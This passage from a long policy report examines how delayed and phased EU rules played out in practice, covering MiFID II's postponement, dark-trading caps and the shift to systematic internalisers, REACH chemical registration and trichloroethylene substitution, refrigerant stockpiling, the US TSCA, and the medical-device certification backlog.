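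ESMA thought it could finish by January 2018 if the detailed technical rules were settled by June 2016. Those rules were also late. The Commission adopted one of the main sets, on how investment firms must organise themselves, on 25 April 2016, which would have left firms little more than eight months to apply it under the original timetable. The Official Journal published it only on 31 March 2017, almost three months after the original start date.

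The Commission proposed the postponement on 10 February 2016. FIA (2016), a derivatives industry trade body, quoted the financial services commissioner, Jonathan Hill, as saying it would "give people another year to prepare properly". Parliament and the member states agreed in June. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1034* (2016) took effect on 1 July, two days before the deadline for writing MiFID II into national law. The Commission had wanted to keep that deadline so that national laws would be ready early, but lawmakers postponed it by a year as well.

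The Commission's proposal changed only dates, but the final directive also widened an exemption for non-financial companies that trade to reduce their commercial risks. A firm that had followed the original text could therefore find that some of its duties had changed along with the date. Firms learned of the proposed delay about eleven months before the original start date and could be certain of it only six months before.

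### Why the conduct rules waited too

The Commission acknowledged that many of MiFID II's rules on how firms treat their customers did not depend on the database. The main exception was the duty to get clients the best available deal, because the required disclosures used the same data on how easily each instrument trades. The Commission could have started the other conduct rules on time, but it did not want firms to build their systems in stages.

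That reason is convincing for a large bank, which executes orders and advises customers through connected systems and would have had to change them twice. It is much weaker for an adviser who only sells investment funds, whose duties had little to do with trading data. The Commission's other objection, the need for transitional rules, was reasonable when ESMA's staff were already behind. But it was about administrative convenience, and investors spent another year under the older protections as a result.

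The Commission did not estimate that cost. It published no separate impact assessment because, it said, the postponement imposed no new obligations. The rule requiring fund managers to pay brokers separately for research also started a year late.

### How brokers prepared to replace a banned system

The extra year also gave brokers time to work around one of the package's bans. Under the old rules, a broker could run a crossing network, a private system that matched its clients' orders with each other. These networks were not regulated as trading venues, so they did not need a waiver to keep orders hidden. Lawmakers banned them as of MiFID II's start date, hoping to move the trades to regulated venues.

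A broker could still act as a systematic internaliser, a firm that regularly trades with its clients using its own money. Unlike a crossing network, which matches buyers with sellers, an internaliser takes on risk. An internaliser that buys 10,000 shares from a client at €20 loses money if the price falls before it can sell them. But if a high-speed trading firm has agreed to buy the same shares from it at almost the same moment and price, the broker takes no risk. It has formally made two trades on its own account, but has in effect done what a crossing network does. If several brokers and trading firms connect their systems in this way, they have something close to an unlicensed exchange.

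Stock exchanges, which stood to lose business, complained to the authorities. Members of the European Parliament raised the matter in December 2016. ESMA's chair, Steven Maijoor, then wrote to the Commission. The National Law Review dates his letter to 1 February 2017, and ESMA (2017) published it on 14 February. According to The TRADE's *ESMA looks to shut down systematic internaliser loophole*, Maijoor warned that some firms then running crossing networks might be setting up linked internalisers to get around the rules, and feared that the practice could spread beyond shares.

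The investment firms replied that each member of such a network traded on its own account, that members communicated in pairs, and that no central system matched their orders. The exchanges answered that members could consult one another so quickly that the distinction meant little. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission responds to concerns regarding SIs operating broker crossing networks* (2017) sets out both positions. The firms were right about the form of the trades, but a ban based only on form would have achieved little.

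By early April ESMA had published its own interpretation. An internaliser would count as a trading venue if it had standing arrangements to pass its trades on without risk, for example with a trading firm that streamed prices to it. Occasional matching was still acceptable. ESMA's guidance does not have the force of law, so Parliament's negotiators asked the Commission to amend the binding text.

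The Commission consulted on a draft of the amendment for four weeks, until 18 July, and adopted it on 28 August. CFA Institute's *MiFID II* (2017), a commentary from the professional body for investment analysts, had said in May that there was too little time for such an amendment. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum (2017), some respondents were worried about banks that move risk between companies in the same group, so the Commission added an exemption for these banks.

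*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2294* appeared in the Official Journal on 13 December 2017, ten months after ESMA's public warning and three weeks before MiFID II applied. Under it, a firm no longer counts as trading on its own account if it joins an arrangement with outside firms to make trades that are riskless in practice. Without the postponement, the ban on crossing networks would have started in January 2017, weeks after members of Parliament had raised the problem, and regulators would have had to deal with the linked networks while they were operating.

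### Trading moved to internalisers anyway

The amendment covered only riskless matching. A high-speed trading firm could still register as an internaliser and trade with brokers' clients at its own risk. The large trading firms Virtu, Citadel and Hudson River set up internalisers before the caps on dark trading began, according to *Banning Dark Pools* (Neumeier, Gozluklu and colleagues, 2021), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.

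The arrangement gave internalisers commercial advantages. They could choose their clients and followed looser rules on price steps than exchanges did. They could also delay reporting some trades, so they had time to offset their positions elsewhere before competitors saw the trades.

Only 14 firms had registered as systematic internalisers before MiFID II. CFA Institute's *MiFID II and Systematic Internalisers* (2018), citing the French markets regulator, the AMF, reported more than 100 by July 2018. The AMF put internalisers' share of trading at 30–40%. Dark pools, which match orders without showing them, had handled about 9% of European share trading in spring 2017. Their volume fell after MiFID II took effect, but the trades went to internalisers or into large blocks exempt from the caps, not to the public exchanges.

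Some of the internalisers' share in the AMF's figure was probably trading that already took place off the exchanges before 2018, so the figure does not mean that a third of all trading left the exchanges that year. Dealers had traded privately with clients before, and the crossing networks' business had to move elsewhere when they closed. Estimates also vary with the shares and trades included. Neumeier and colleagues found that internalisers handled 24% of trading in the shares of a group of large and medium-sized British companies in early 2018.

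The amount internalisers disclose matters as much as their share of trading. They must publish prices for small quantities but can trade larger amounts at other prices. *Quantifying Systematic Internalisers' Activity* (Lucas, 2020) examined their role in French shares for the AMF. According to The TRADE's *French regulator says SIs contribution to transparency is very limited*, they had to publish prices in advance for only 22% of the value they traded during the exchange's continuous session. The other 78% gave investors little more advance information than dark pool trades would have.

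ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR Review Report* (2020) concluded that the package had not fully achieved its aim of making markets more transparent. Between 2022 and 2025, trading continued to shift from the exchanges' continuous public order books to internalisers and several kinds of auction, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable*.

### The dark-trading caps started ten weeks late

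Dark pools usually trade at the midpoint between the best public buying and selling prices. If buyers are offering €9.98 for a share and sellers are asking €10.02, the pool matches orders at €10.00. Both sides get a better price than on the exchange, and a large investor can sell without alerting the market. But the pool depends on public prices that its traders do not help set, so if too much trading moves there, public prices become less reliable.

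Lawmakers therefore set two limits on dark trading in each share, measured over the previous twelve months. If one venue's dark trading exceeded 4% of all trading in the share, that venue had to stop it for six months. If dark trading across all venues exceeded 8%, they all had to stop. The caps covered trades at the public midpoint and some negotiated trades, but not large blocks.

Markus Ferber, who led the European Parliament's work on MiFID II, warned that the caps might be unworkable because European trading data was too poor, and that they might simply push trades to internalisers. The data problem appeared within a week of the start. ESMA opened its system for submissions on 16 October 2017, but the twelve-month period ended on 31 December and venues had to send everything by 5 January.

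ESMA expected data on about 30,000 instruments. Three quarters of venues sent files, but ESMA had complete data for only about 650 instruments, or 2%, most of them rarely traded. On 9 January it delayed the first calculations until March (ESMA, 2018).

A share's data is complete only if every venue that trades it has reported, so reports from three quarters of venues can produce few usable results. If each venue independently had a 75% chance of sending complete data, a share traded on five venues would have a 24% chance of being complete (0.75⁵), and one traded on ten venues a 6% chance. Results were therefore hardest to calculate for the most widely traded shares, for which the caps mattered most.

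ESMA published the first results on 7 March in *MiFID II* (2018). Of the 18,644 instruments with data for January, 727 had exceeded the 8% limit and another 17 had exceeded the 4% limit on a single venue. The suspensions began on 12 March, almost ten weeks after the law started to apply. Barnes reported in *Dark trading limits to apply from March after reporting failures* that ESMA had first said it intended the caps to apply in full from January, but did not enforce them retroactively. Venues kept sending data late, and in 2020 ESMA was still publishing its results a month behind schedule.

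Trading firms were already adapting. Posit Auction, a new auction service, opened on 3 January, and its operator expected volumes to rise despite the delay, according to Markets Media. Large blocks had grown from 12% of dark trading in January 2016 to 29% two years later.

### Where the trades went

Two groups of economists compared shares affected by the caps with unaffected shares. Johann, Putniņš and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Dark Trading*, weighted the comparison by how likely each share was to exceed the 8% limit, because shares with heavy dark trading differ from others in size and liquidity. As a check, they compared shares just above and just below the limit. They also looked at 24 shares that should have been suspended but were not, because venues had reported poorly.

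They found that public order books gained about 1 percentage point of trading. Alternatives that show investors little or nothing in advance together gained almost three times as much: periodic auctions 1.3 points, internalisers 0.8 and block-trading venues 0.6. A periodic auction collects orders for less than a second and then executes them together at one price. It counts as transparent under the law because it publishes an expected price and volume during that time, though not the individual orders.

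Neumeier and colleagues used British transaction records that identified individual traders. They compared 257 capped shares with 72 others, using the regression

sⱼₜ = αⱼ + γₜ + δ(cappedⱼ × afterₜ) + εⱼₜ

Here sⱼₜ is the percentage of trading in share j at time t that takes place on a given type of venue. The terms αⱼ, γₜ and εⱼₜ are defined as in the GDPR vendor regression, with shares in place of websites. The coefficient of interest is δ, the extra change in sⱼₜ for the capped shares after 12 March. The table gives the results for the capped shares.

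| Type of trading | Share in the four weeks before the caps | Share in the first month of the caps | Change relative to uncapped shares (δ, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public order books | 36.7% | 36.2% | +1.29 |
| Systematic internalisers | 24.0% | 24.6% | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Off-book deals | 20.1% | 24.2% | +1.38 (not significant) |
| Opening, midday and closing auctions | 10.4% | 10.5% | +1.09 |
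| Dark pools | 6.0% | 0.0% | −5.43 |
| Large dark blocks | 2.2% | 2.4% | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Periodic auctions | 0.5% | 2.1% | +1.19 |

Public order books lost market share in both groups of stocks, but their δ is positive because they lost less in the capped ones. Both studies found that public order books recovered only a small part of the lost dark trading and that periodic auctions gained over a percentage point. Johann and colleagues found that internalisers gained too, while Neumeier and colleagues found almost no gain.

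Both results are consistent with the much larger shift to internalisers described above. Neumeier and colleagues' figures begin on 12 February 2018, weeks after the new internalisers began operating. Any trading that moved to them in anticipation of the caps is already in the 24% starting share, so it does not appear as an effect of the caps. The caps' total effect on where people traded was probably larger than either study could measure.

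When the first suspensions ended in September 2018, dark pools quickly regained 4.5% of trading in the released shares. The share traded in periodic auctions fell from 3.4% to 1.6% but stayed well above its starting level of 0.5%. Some traders evidently preferred dark pools and had used the auctions as a substitute, while others stayed with the auctions.

The caps had little effect on investors. Neumeier and colleagues followed 58,437 large orders from 989 investors and measured how far the average price had moved against the investor since the order began. This cost did not change significantly when the caps began or ended, even for investors who had relied heavily on dark pools. Johann and colleagues found no change in the gap between buying and selling prices, and a slight deterioration in how efficiently prices adjusted. But Guagliano and colleagues (2020), cited by Neumeier and colleagues,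 found that markets became more liquid while the caps were in force. Overall, the evidence that the caps improved public prices is weak.

In 2020 ESMA recommended dropping the 4% limit, because when one venue had to stop, its trades moved to other dark pools and pushed the share over the 8% limit anyway. Lawmakers eventually replaced both limits with a single cap that covers only trades at the public midpoint, starting in October 2025, according to ESMA's *Double Volume Cap Mechanism*.

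### Paying for research

Fund managers had long received brokers' reports on companies in return for sending them trades. The funds' investors paid the commissions on those trades, so managers had little reason to ask whether the reports were worth the money. MiFID II's research rule required managers to pay for research themselves or charge investors openly for it.

Fang, Hope and colleagues (*Review of Accounting Studies*, 2020) and Guo and Mota (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2021) compared European companies with companies elsewhere before and after January 2018, and both found that fewer brokers' analysts covered European companies afterwards. Guo and Mota found the decline among large companies, which many analysts had followed, but not among small and medium-sized ones. The analysts who stopped tended to be less accurate, so the remaining forecasts were better on average.

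These comparisons are less able to detect what happened before 2018. Several large fund managers announced during 2017 that they would pay for research out of their own profits, so brokers had good reason to expect smaller budgets. Any analyst cuts that banks made that year lowered the baseline for measuring the later decline, so the estimates may be too small. Companies outside Europe are also an imperfect comparison group, because a global bank that loses research income in London may cut analysts in New York too.

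Lawmakers have since reversed most of the rule. In 2021 the EU let managers and brokers combine the payments again for research on companies worth up to €1 billion, in the hope of reviving coverage of smaller companies. If Guo and Mota are right, these smaller companies were not the ones that had lost analysts. In 2024 the EU removed the size limit, effective June 2026, and the UK also allowed combined payments again. Managers and brokers had more than three and a half years to prepare for the separate-payment rule, and it applied in its original form for just over four years.

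## Chemicals: long phase-ins, stockpiling and substitution

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), the EU's main chemicals law, takes effect over much longer periods than MiFID II, and lawmakers intended some of the delay. They adopted it on 18 December 2006, and it entered into force on 1 June 2007. Companies had to register the chemicals they already sold by one of three deadlines, the last in 2018. Officials also identify especially hazardous substances and set a "sunset date" for each, after which nobody may use it without permission. The registration deadlines held, but decisions on hazardous substances have run far behind the law's time limits.

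### Up to eleven years to register existing chemicals

Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on its hazards and uses. ECHA explained in 2013 that new chemicals had to be registered at once, while existing ones got extended deadlines, which came earliest for the largest quantities.

| Deadline | Tonnes per company per year | Existing substances registered | Dossiers |
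|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | Over 1,000 | About 3,400 | About 20,000 |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 9,000 |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 | 10,708, of which 7,462 for the first time | 33,363 |

The figures for 2010 and 2013 come from a presentation by Viñas of ECHA, and those for 2018 from the Food Packaging Forum. Companies also had to register the most hazardous substances in the middle band by 2010. That exception helped only with substances already known to be hazardous, and one purpose of registration was to identify hazards. A company selling 50 tonnes a year of a little-studied chemical had until 2018 to register it.

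Firms tended to leave the work until late. Before the 2018 deadline, ECHA noticed that some were deliberately delaying the decision whether to register until late 2016 or early 2017. Companies selling the same substance usually file together through a lead company, so one late lead company holds up the rest. After the 2013 deadline, ECHA's director, Geert Dancet, complained that many lead companies had filed in the final days, according to *2923 more chemicals registered by industry under REACH*. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 638 requests for special treatment from firms whose required data were not ready by the last deadline. Only 76 of these requests were rejected or withdrawn.

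Some companies seem to have left the market instead. The compliance firm 3E reported that 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances over the three deadlines, fewer than the 30,000 projected before the law began. ECHA suggested that European production had changed since then and that some companies may have decided not to pay to register.

Companies could meet the deadline with poor data. ECHA has three weeks to check that a dossier is complete, and the law does not let it judge quality at that stage, according to *The Need for Speed* (Santos, Buonsante and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups. Companies never updated 64% of the registrations they made between 2008 and 2017.

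REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. The EU raised this minimum to 20% in 2020. By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked 5.7% of the 2010 dossiers for quantities above 100 tonnes, and about 70% of those checks covered only selected parts (*Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*). In *Broken chemical controls?* (PackagingInsights, 2022), Tatiana Santos of the EEB said that officials found unreliable hazard data in 93% of the dossiers they checked. The rate for all dossiers is probably lower, because ECHA chooses some dossiers that it already has concerns about. Even so, many firms met the registration deadline with dossiers that officials then had to spend years correcting.

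### From the Candidate List to the sunset date

An EU country, or ECHA at the Commission's request, can propose identifying a substance as "of very high concern", for example because it causes cancer or builds up in living things. After a 45-day consultation, the substance can be added to a public Candidate List. Suppliers must then give customers safety information and disclose which products contain the substance, but they can still sell it.

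About every two years, ECHA recommends which candidates to move to a second list, the Authorisation List. The Commission makes the decision and sets the sunset date. Companies that want to continue after that date must apply, usually at least 18 months before it. They need to show either that they control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. An application costs about €200,000 per use on average, according to an ECHA survey of applicants.

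Under REACH, a company that applies in time may keep using the substance until the Commission decides, even if the sunset date has passed. A slow decision therefore prolongs legal use, whereas under the GDPR a slow regulator left websites unsure what it would punish.

The lists have also grown slowly. The Commission expected the Candidate List to hold 400 to 500 substances by 2020, according to *SVHC in imported articles*. In August 2022, ECHA counted 224 entries, 59 of which had reached the Authorisation List.

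### Trichloroethylene, from listing to the last legal use

Trichloroethylene is a solvent that metalworking firms used to remove grease from parts. It does not burn easily and works on many materials, but it causes cancer. *Substitution of trichloroethylene in metal parts cleaning in the European Union* (Andersson and Slunge, 2021) traces its regulation under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law.

| Date | Event |
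|---|---|
| June 2010 | Trichloroethylene joins the Candidate List |
| April 2013 | It moves to the Authorisation List |
| August and October 2014 | Two suppliers, Blue Cube (then part of Dow) and Chimcomplex, apply on behalf of more than 650 metal-cleaning firms |
| 21 April 2016 | Sunset date |
| February 2017 | The Commission grants Chimcomplex's application |
| August 2018 | The Commission grants Blue Cube's application |
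| February 2019 | Chimcomplex's permission ends |
| October 2020 | Blue Cube's permission ends |

The sunset date passed before the Commission had decided either case. Machinery's *Trichloroethylene degreaser solvent passes its sunset date* reported the next month that firms with suitable equipment were still being supplied, although the Commission had not yet given its approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10.8.2018* (2018) came almost four years after Blue Cube had applied. It granted 54 months, counted from the sunset date, so more than half of that time had already passed.

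Delay also lengthened Chimcomplex's permission. ECHA's committee had proposed 26 months, ending in June 2018. Companies must apply for renewal 18 months before a permission ends, so Chimcomplex would have had to apply by December 2016, two months before the Commission made its decision. The Commission therefore allowed 34 months.

Only 38 companies told ECHA that they were using the solvent under these permissions. Andersson and Slunge conclude that many of the others had stopped while the applications were pending, though the count would miss any firm that failed to notify. Because their supplier had applied, the firms that stopped could look for a replacement without paying for an application of their own, and they had a legal fallback if the search failed.

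Neither supplier asked to renew, so legal use in metal cleaning ended more than ten years after the first listing. Some other uses continued, including one that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.10.2022* (2022) authorised for Blue Cube's distributor, Safechem.

### How long the steps take

Santos and colleagues analysed 1,109 chemicals that had entered the EU's systems since 2007. Adding up every step, they estimated that the EU takes 19 years and 3 months to restrict a dangerous use of a chemical, and 22 years and 11 months to phase a chemical out through authorisation.

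Those totals are partly based on assumptions. ECHA did not track how long some early evaluations took, so the EEB assumed five years for checking dossiers and seven for evaluating the substance. It acknowledged that the two usually partly overlap, and many chemicals do not go through both. Without those twelve years, the totals fall to about seven and eleven years. On the other hand, the EEB gave many undecided cases an invented decision date of 1 March 2022, which makes the later steps look shorter than they were.

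The figures for individual steps are more reliable. Adding a substance to the Candidate List took about six months, but the Commission took almost two years to move one to the Authorisation List. The Commission then took more than a year to decide on applications to continue using a substance, and about half of those applications were still undecided when the EEB published its report.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reached a similar conclusion about the Commission. The Commission took 14.5 months on average to draft a decision on an application, although the law gives it three. It answered the Ombudsman's written questions about these delays, but the Ombudsman found that it had offered no clear and comprehensive plan for dealing with them, and maintained a finding of maladministration.

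### Whether listing changes use before a ban

Firms can know a sunset date years ahead. The economist Coria, in *Political Economy of Listing of Substances of Very High Concern*, describes the Candidate List as advance information for industry. If companies act on it, delays by officials matter less, because much of the benefit comes before the ban.

The best test comes from Sweden, where companies must report yearly volumes of hazardous chemicals. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* (2021) followed 97 substances there from 1992 to 2016. All were on the Candidate List by the end, and 36 had moved to the Authorisation List. ECHA combined the 61 others into a weighted mix whose volumes had tracked those of the 36 before they moved, and then measured how far the two diverged. The average difference in the logarithm of volume was −0.528. Converted to a percentage, the reduction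 is

1 − e^(−0.528) = 0.41,

or 41%. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3% to 64%, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. Before the move, the two groups had followed similar trends, and a test with a false, earlier listing date found no effect.

Much of this reduction probably came before any ban. The data stop in 2016, and the first sunset dates fell in 2014 and 2015, so many of the years ECHA counted as "after listing" passed while firms were still preparing for the bans. The estimate also leaves out any cut firms made when a substance first became a candidate, because the comparison substances were candidates too. The European Environment Agency's *Changes of market volumes of chemical subject to authorisation in 2010-2021* cautions that the result may not hold across the EU, since other member states do not require such regular reporting.

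Evidence for the Candidate List alone is weaker. ECHA compared factories' reported releases of three candidate substances into water with those of 14 other pollutants. Releases of 1,2-dichloroethane, a chemical used mainly to make PVC plastic, fell by about 66% between 2011 and 2017 relative to the comparison group. ECHA thought it plausible that firms had cut their use because they expected further restrictions.

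A later ECHA report gives a reason to doubt that explanation. More than 99% of 1,2-dichloroethane use is exempt from authorisation because factories consume the chemical in making PVC, so the threat of a sunset date gave those factories little reason to stop using it. They may have contained their waste better, or the small remaining uses may have caused an unusually large share of the releases. ECHA estimated a 74% fall for a second group of chemicals, but the result failed the false-date test. It could not build a good comparison for the third group.

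Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2022), in *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation*, studied what gets a chemical onto the Candidate List, not how its use changes afterwards. They found that a chemical's hazards influenced listing, particularly damage to fertility, but that economic interests conflicted with the aim of reducing hazards. If officials are more willing to list chemicals that industry is already abandoning, some of any fall in use after listing would have happened anyway.

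ECHA's later report, *Changes of market volumes of chemicals subject to authorisation in 2010-21* (2022), covers the whole EU and separates the years before each sunset date from the years after it.

| Substances on the Authorisation List | Tonnes sold in 2010 | Change from 2010 to sunset date | Change from sunset date to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five phthalates (plastic softeners) | 247,000 | −84% | −42% |
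| Coal tar pitch and anthracene oil | 970,000 | −19% | −14% |
| All others | 100,000 | −33% | −75% |

Companies had largely abandoned the phthalates before they needed permission to use them. Trichloroethylene sales, by contrast, fell 1% a year before the sunset date and 19% a year after it. But ECHA's chart marks 2014 as the sunset year, when the legal date was April 2016, so some of the fall that ECHA counted as coming after the ban may have happened late in the preparation window.

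ECHA does not claim that authorisation caused these changes, because it had no comparison group. Companies need not report their volumes every year, so ECHA often filled gaps in the data by carrying the last known figure forward. For one flame retardant, this made sales appear to continue for years after they had stopped.

### Replacing one solvent with its close relative

Andersson and Slunge surveyed companies that had stopped using trichloroethylene, a listed chemical, and got 19 usable answers. Twelve firms had replaced it with perchloroethylene, which has a similar structure, and two with methylene chloride, another chlorinated solvent. EU law classifies trichloroethylene as a substance that "may cause cancer" and the two replacements as suspected of causing it.

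Cost explains the choice of perchloroethylene, which works in the old machines after small changes. Firms reported paying €12,400 on average for these changes, while two firms that bought new equipment to clean with alcohols paid €100,000 and €800,000. Andersson and Slunge note that this comparison overstates perchloroethylene's cost advantage, because many of the old machines would soon have needed replacing anyway. Two surveyed firms still used a type of machine that the permissions for trichloroethylene had excluded because it lets more vapour escape.

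More time would probably not have helped. Twelve of the 19 firms said that a longer permission would not have changed their choice, and ten switched in 2019 or 2020, just before the final date. The sample is small, mostly British and limited to the slowest firms, so it doesn't show what firms that switched earlier chose. Still, if firms intend to buy the cheapest permitted substitute, more time to prepare only lets them buy it later.

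Latvia evaluated perchloroethylene for the EU in 2013 and concluded that it needed no further controls. Other replacements were harder for regulators to follow. Makers of plastic insulation replaced the flame retardant HBCDD with a polymer, and ECHA does not know how much of it they sell because companies do not have to register polymers. Makers of plastics increased their use of three alternatives to the listed phthalates by an estimated 70,000 tonnes, and ECHA later concluded that two of them also needed EU-wide restrictions. The campaign group HEAL noted that manufacturers replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S, which then joined the Candidate List too.

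*REACH authorisation and the substitution of hazardous chemicals* (Slunge, Andersson and Sterner, 2022) recommends regulating similar chemicals as a group and charging fees that encourage safer substitutes. ECHA also supported regulating chemicals in groups in its review of trichloroethylene, summarised in Certifico's *Impacts of REACH authorisation of trichloroethylene*. Group rules would remove the cheapest way to avoid regulation, which is switching to a similar unregulated chemical, but they affect more companies at once and so are likely to meet more opposition.

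The Commission has been slow to apply this approach. In April 2022 it published a roadmap for restricting 22 groups of hazardous substances. Four years later it had not begun the process for seven groups and had "effectively frozen" seven more, according to a progress check by the EEB and the legal charity ClientEarth, reported in e-mc2.gr's *Largest-ever ban on toxic chemicals in EU hit by ‘extremely frustrating’ delays*.

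A wider revision of REACH is also behind schedule. The Commission planned to propose it by the end of 2022, then postponed it to the end of 2023, too late for Parliament to pass it before the 2024 elections, according to Agence Europe's *Delayed REACH review hurts public health and industry competitiveness, say NGOs* (2023). The Commission missed that date and a further target of late 2025. Until a revision passes, companies and officials continue to follow the 2006 procedures.

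### Buying ahead of a quota

A metalworking firm would have gained little by stockpiling trichloroethylene, because a REACH sunset date bans use as well as sale. Other laws restrict only new supplies, which gives firms a reason to stockpile before the restrictions take effect.

The EU's 2014 regulation on fluorinated gases covers powerful greenhouse gases used mostly in refrigerators and air conditioning. It limited how much of the most common type, hydrofluorocarbons, companies could put on the market from January 2015. The cap began at the average for 2009 to 2012, fell to 63% of that level in 2018, and was to reach 21% by 2030. Gas imported before 2015 did not count towards the cap. Imports rose steeply in 2014 and dropped back in 2015, so users could draw on stocks during the cap's first year.

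Lawmakers did remove one motive for stockpiling by basing each established company's first quota on its sales from 2009 to 2012, so importing more in 2014 did not increase that quota. If they had used the latest year's sales, importers who stockpiled would have gained a bigger quota as well as the stock itself.

Refrigerant imports alone cannot show how much of a rise comes from buying ahead, because demand also changes with the weather and the economy. The truck study by Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins is better evidence of buying ahead, because it controlled for economic conditions and still found a spike in sales matched by a later slump.

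A short-lived shift in sales can affect pollution for years. Suppose buyers bring forward 4,000 truck purchases a month for six months. Sales return to normal half a year after the standard begins, but 24,000 trucks with the older engines remain on the road for their working lives. Stockpiled refrigerant also escapes over many years, when equipment leaks or is scrapped. Lawmakers can limit these effects by restricting use as well as sale, as REACH does, or by giving less notice, but shorter notice also gives manufacturers less time to develop a cleaner product.

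### The American law: grandfathering, then deadlines

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set no registration deadlines for existing chemicals. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but about 62,000 already in use could stay on the market without a safety review. To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban, and over the law's first four decades the EPA restricted only a handful of existing chemicals.

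Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016. The EPA had to begin evaluating ten chemicals within six months and finish each evaluation within three years, or three and a half with an extension. After finding an unreasonable risk, it had two years to issue a final rule, and it could extend that deadline too. On paper, the American deadlines are stricter than those in REACH, which mainly limit how long the European Commission can take to draft decisions.

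The first ten evaluations were due by June 2020. The EPA finished one that month and the other nine, including those of trichloroethylene and perchloroethylene, over the next seven months. The asbestos evaluation covered only some uses. Andersson and Slunge report that the agency found unreasonable risks in 52 of 54 uses of trichloroethylene and 59 of 61 uses of perchloroethylene. Those findings make it unclear how much European workers gained from the switch.

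The EPA issued final rules on both solvents in December 2024, four years after the evaluations, twice the normal limit. It banned trichloroethylene, with longer phase-outs for some uses, but allowed industrial degreasing with perchloroethylene under workplace exposure controls. American metalworking firms can therefore make the same substitution as European ones, with stricter limits on exposure. Companies and other groups challenged the trichloroethylene rule in court, and during 2025 the EPA repeatedly postponed the safety conditions attached to the rule's temporary exemptions.

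## Medical devices: too few certifiers and repeated extensions

A chemical company could meet a REACH deadline with a poor dossier and correct it later, but a pacemaker manufacturer needs a certificate before it can sell its products in the EU. Only notified bodies can issue these certificates. They are private organisations that EU states have authorised to certify products. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, required every notified body to requalify before certifying anything under the new rules. Too few qualified in time, and lawmakers have since postponed the main dates twice.

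### What the regulation changed

The MDR covers products from plasters and wheelchairs to hip implants and diagnostic software. It replaced two directives from 1990 and 1993, under which notified bodies already checked the riskier products, though not always well. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate from a German notified body. The scandal helped persuade lawmakers to tighten the rules.

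The MDR requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers, who must keep collecting data after a device goes on sale. It also moved some products, including much medical software, into higher risk classes, so companies that used to declare their own products safe now need a notified body. For most devices, the notified body audits the company's quality management system and checks a sample of its technical files. For the riskiest, it examines each product.

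Every notified body had to apply to its national authority for a new authorisation, and experts from the Commission and other member states joined the inspection. The first qualified in January 2019, 21 months after lawmakers adopted the regulation and 16 months before its original application date. Manufacturers could not apply until a notified body had qualified, so in practice they had much less than the planned three years to prepare.

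Guidance was late too. In April 2020, a month before the MDR was due to apply, the committee of national device authorities published its guidance on how much clinical evidence an existing device needed.

A sister law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), covers tests on samples such as blood, including HIV tests. Manufacturers used to certify most of these tests themselves, but a notified body must now certify most of them.

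| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | Lawmakers adopt both regulations. The MDR is to apply from 26 May 2020 and the IVDR from 26 May 2022 |
| April 2020 | Lawmakers move the MDR's application date to 26 May 2021 because of the pandemic |
| January 2022 | Lawmakers give older diagnostic tests more time, four months before the IVDR applies |
| March 2023 | Lawmakers let older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk |
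| June 2024 | Lawmakers extend the time for older diagnostic tests again, to the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 |
| December 2025 | The Commission proposes to simplify both regulations |

From the start, the MDR let a manufacturer with a valid old certificate keep selling a device until May 2024 if it made no significant change to the design. The 2023 amendment lengthened that period. It also removed the "sell-off date", after which distributors would have had to stop selling devices already in stock, as Citeline's *Proposal To Amend MDR/IVDR May Pass ‘Final Step’ Before Adoption Next Week* reported. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to the notified bodies' lack of capacity.

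### The queue in numbers

The Commission pays for regular surveys of every notified body. The figures below come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which combines its own surveys since 2023 with the Commission's earlier ones. The figures for applications and certificates are running totals under the MDR. The surveys count notified bodies only from 2023, and that count covers both regulations.

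| Date | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | – | 1,840 | 224 | 12 |
| April 2022 | – | 6,188 | 1,069 | 17 |
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 | 27 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 34 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 43 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

Three months before the MDR began to apply, notified bodies had issued 224 certificates across the EU. When lawmakers agreed on the second extension in March 2023, the total was still below 3,000.

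Members of Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, issued about 700 MDR certificates in 2021, 1,500 in 2022, 2,400 in 2023 and 4,800 in 2024, according to its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). In 2025 they issued about 4,300, although the association had gained two members. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a slowdown across both regulations in *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. The Commission's surveys show no fall, with about 5,200 new certificates in the year to February 2025 and 5,800 in the following year. But several notified bodies changed how they count during that period, so it is safer to say that output was no longer growing quickly.

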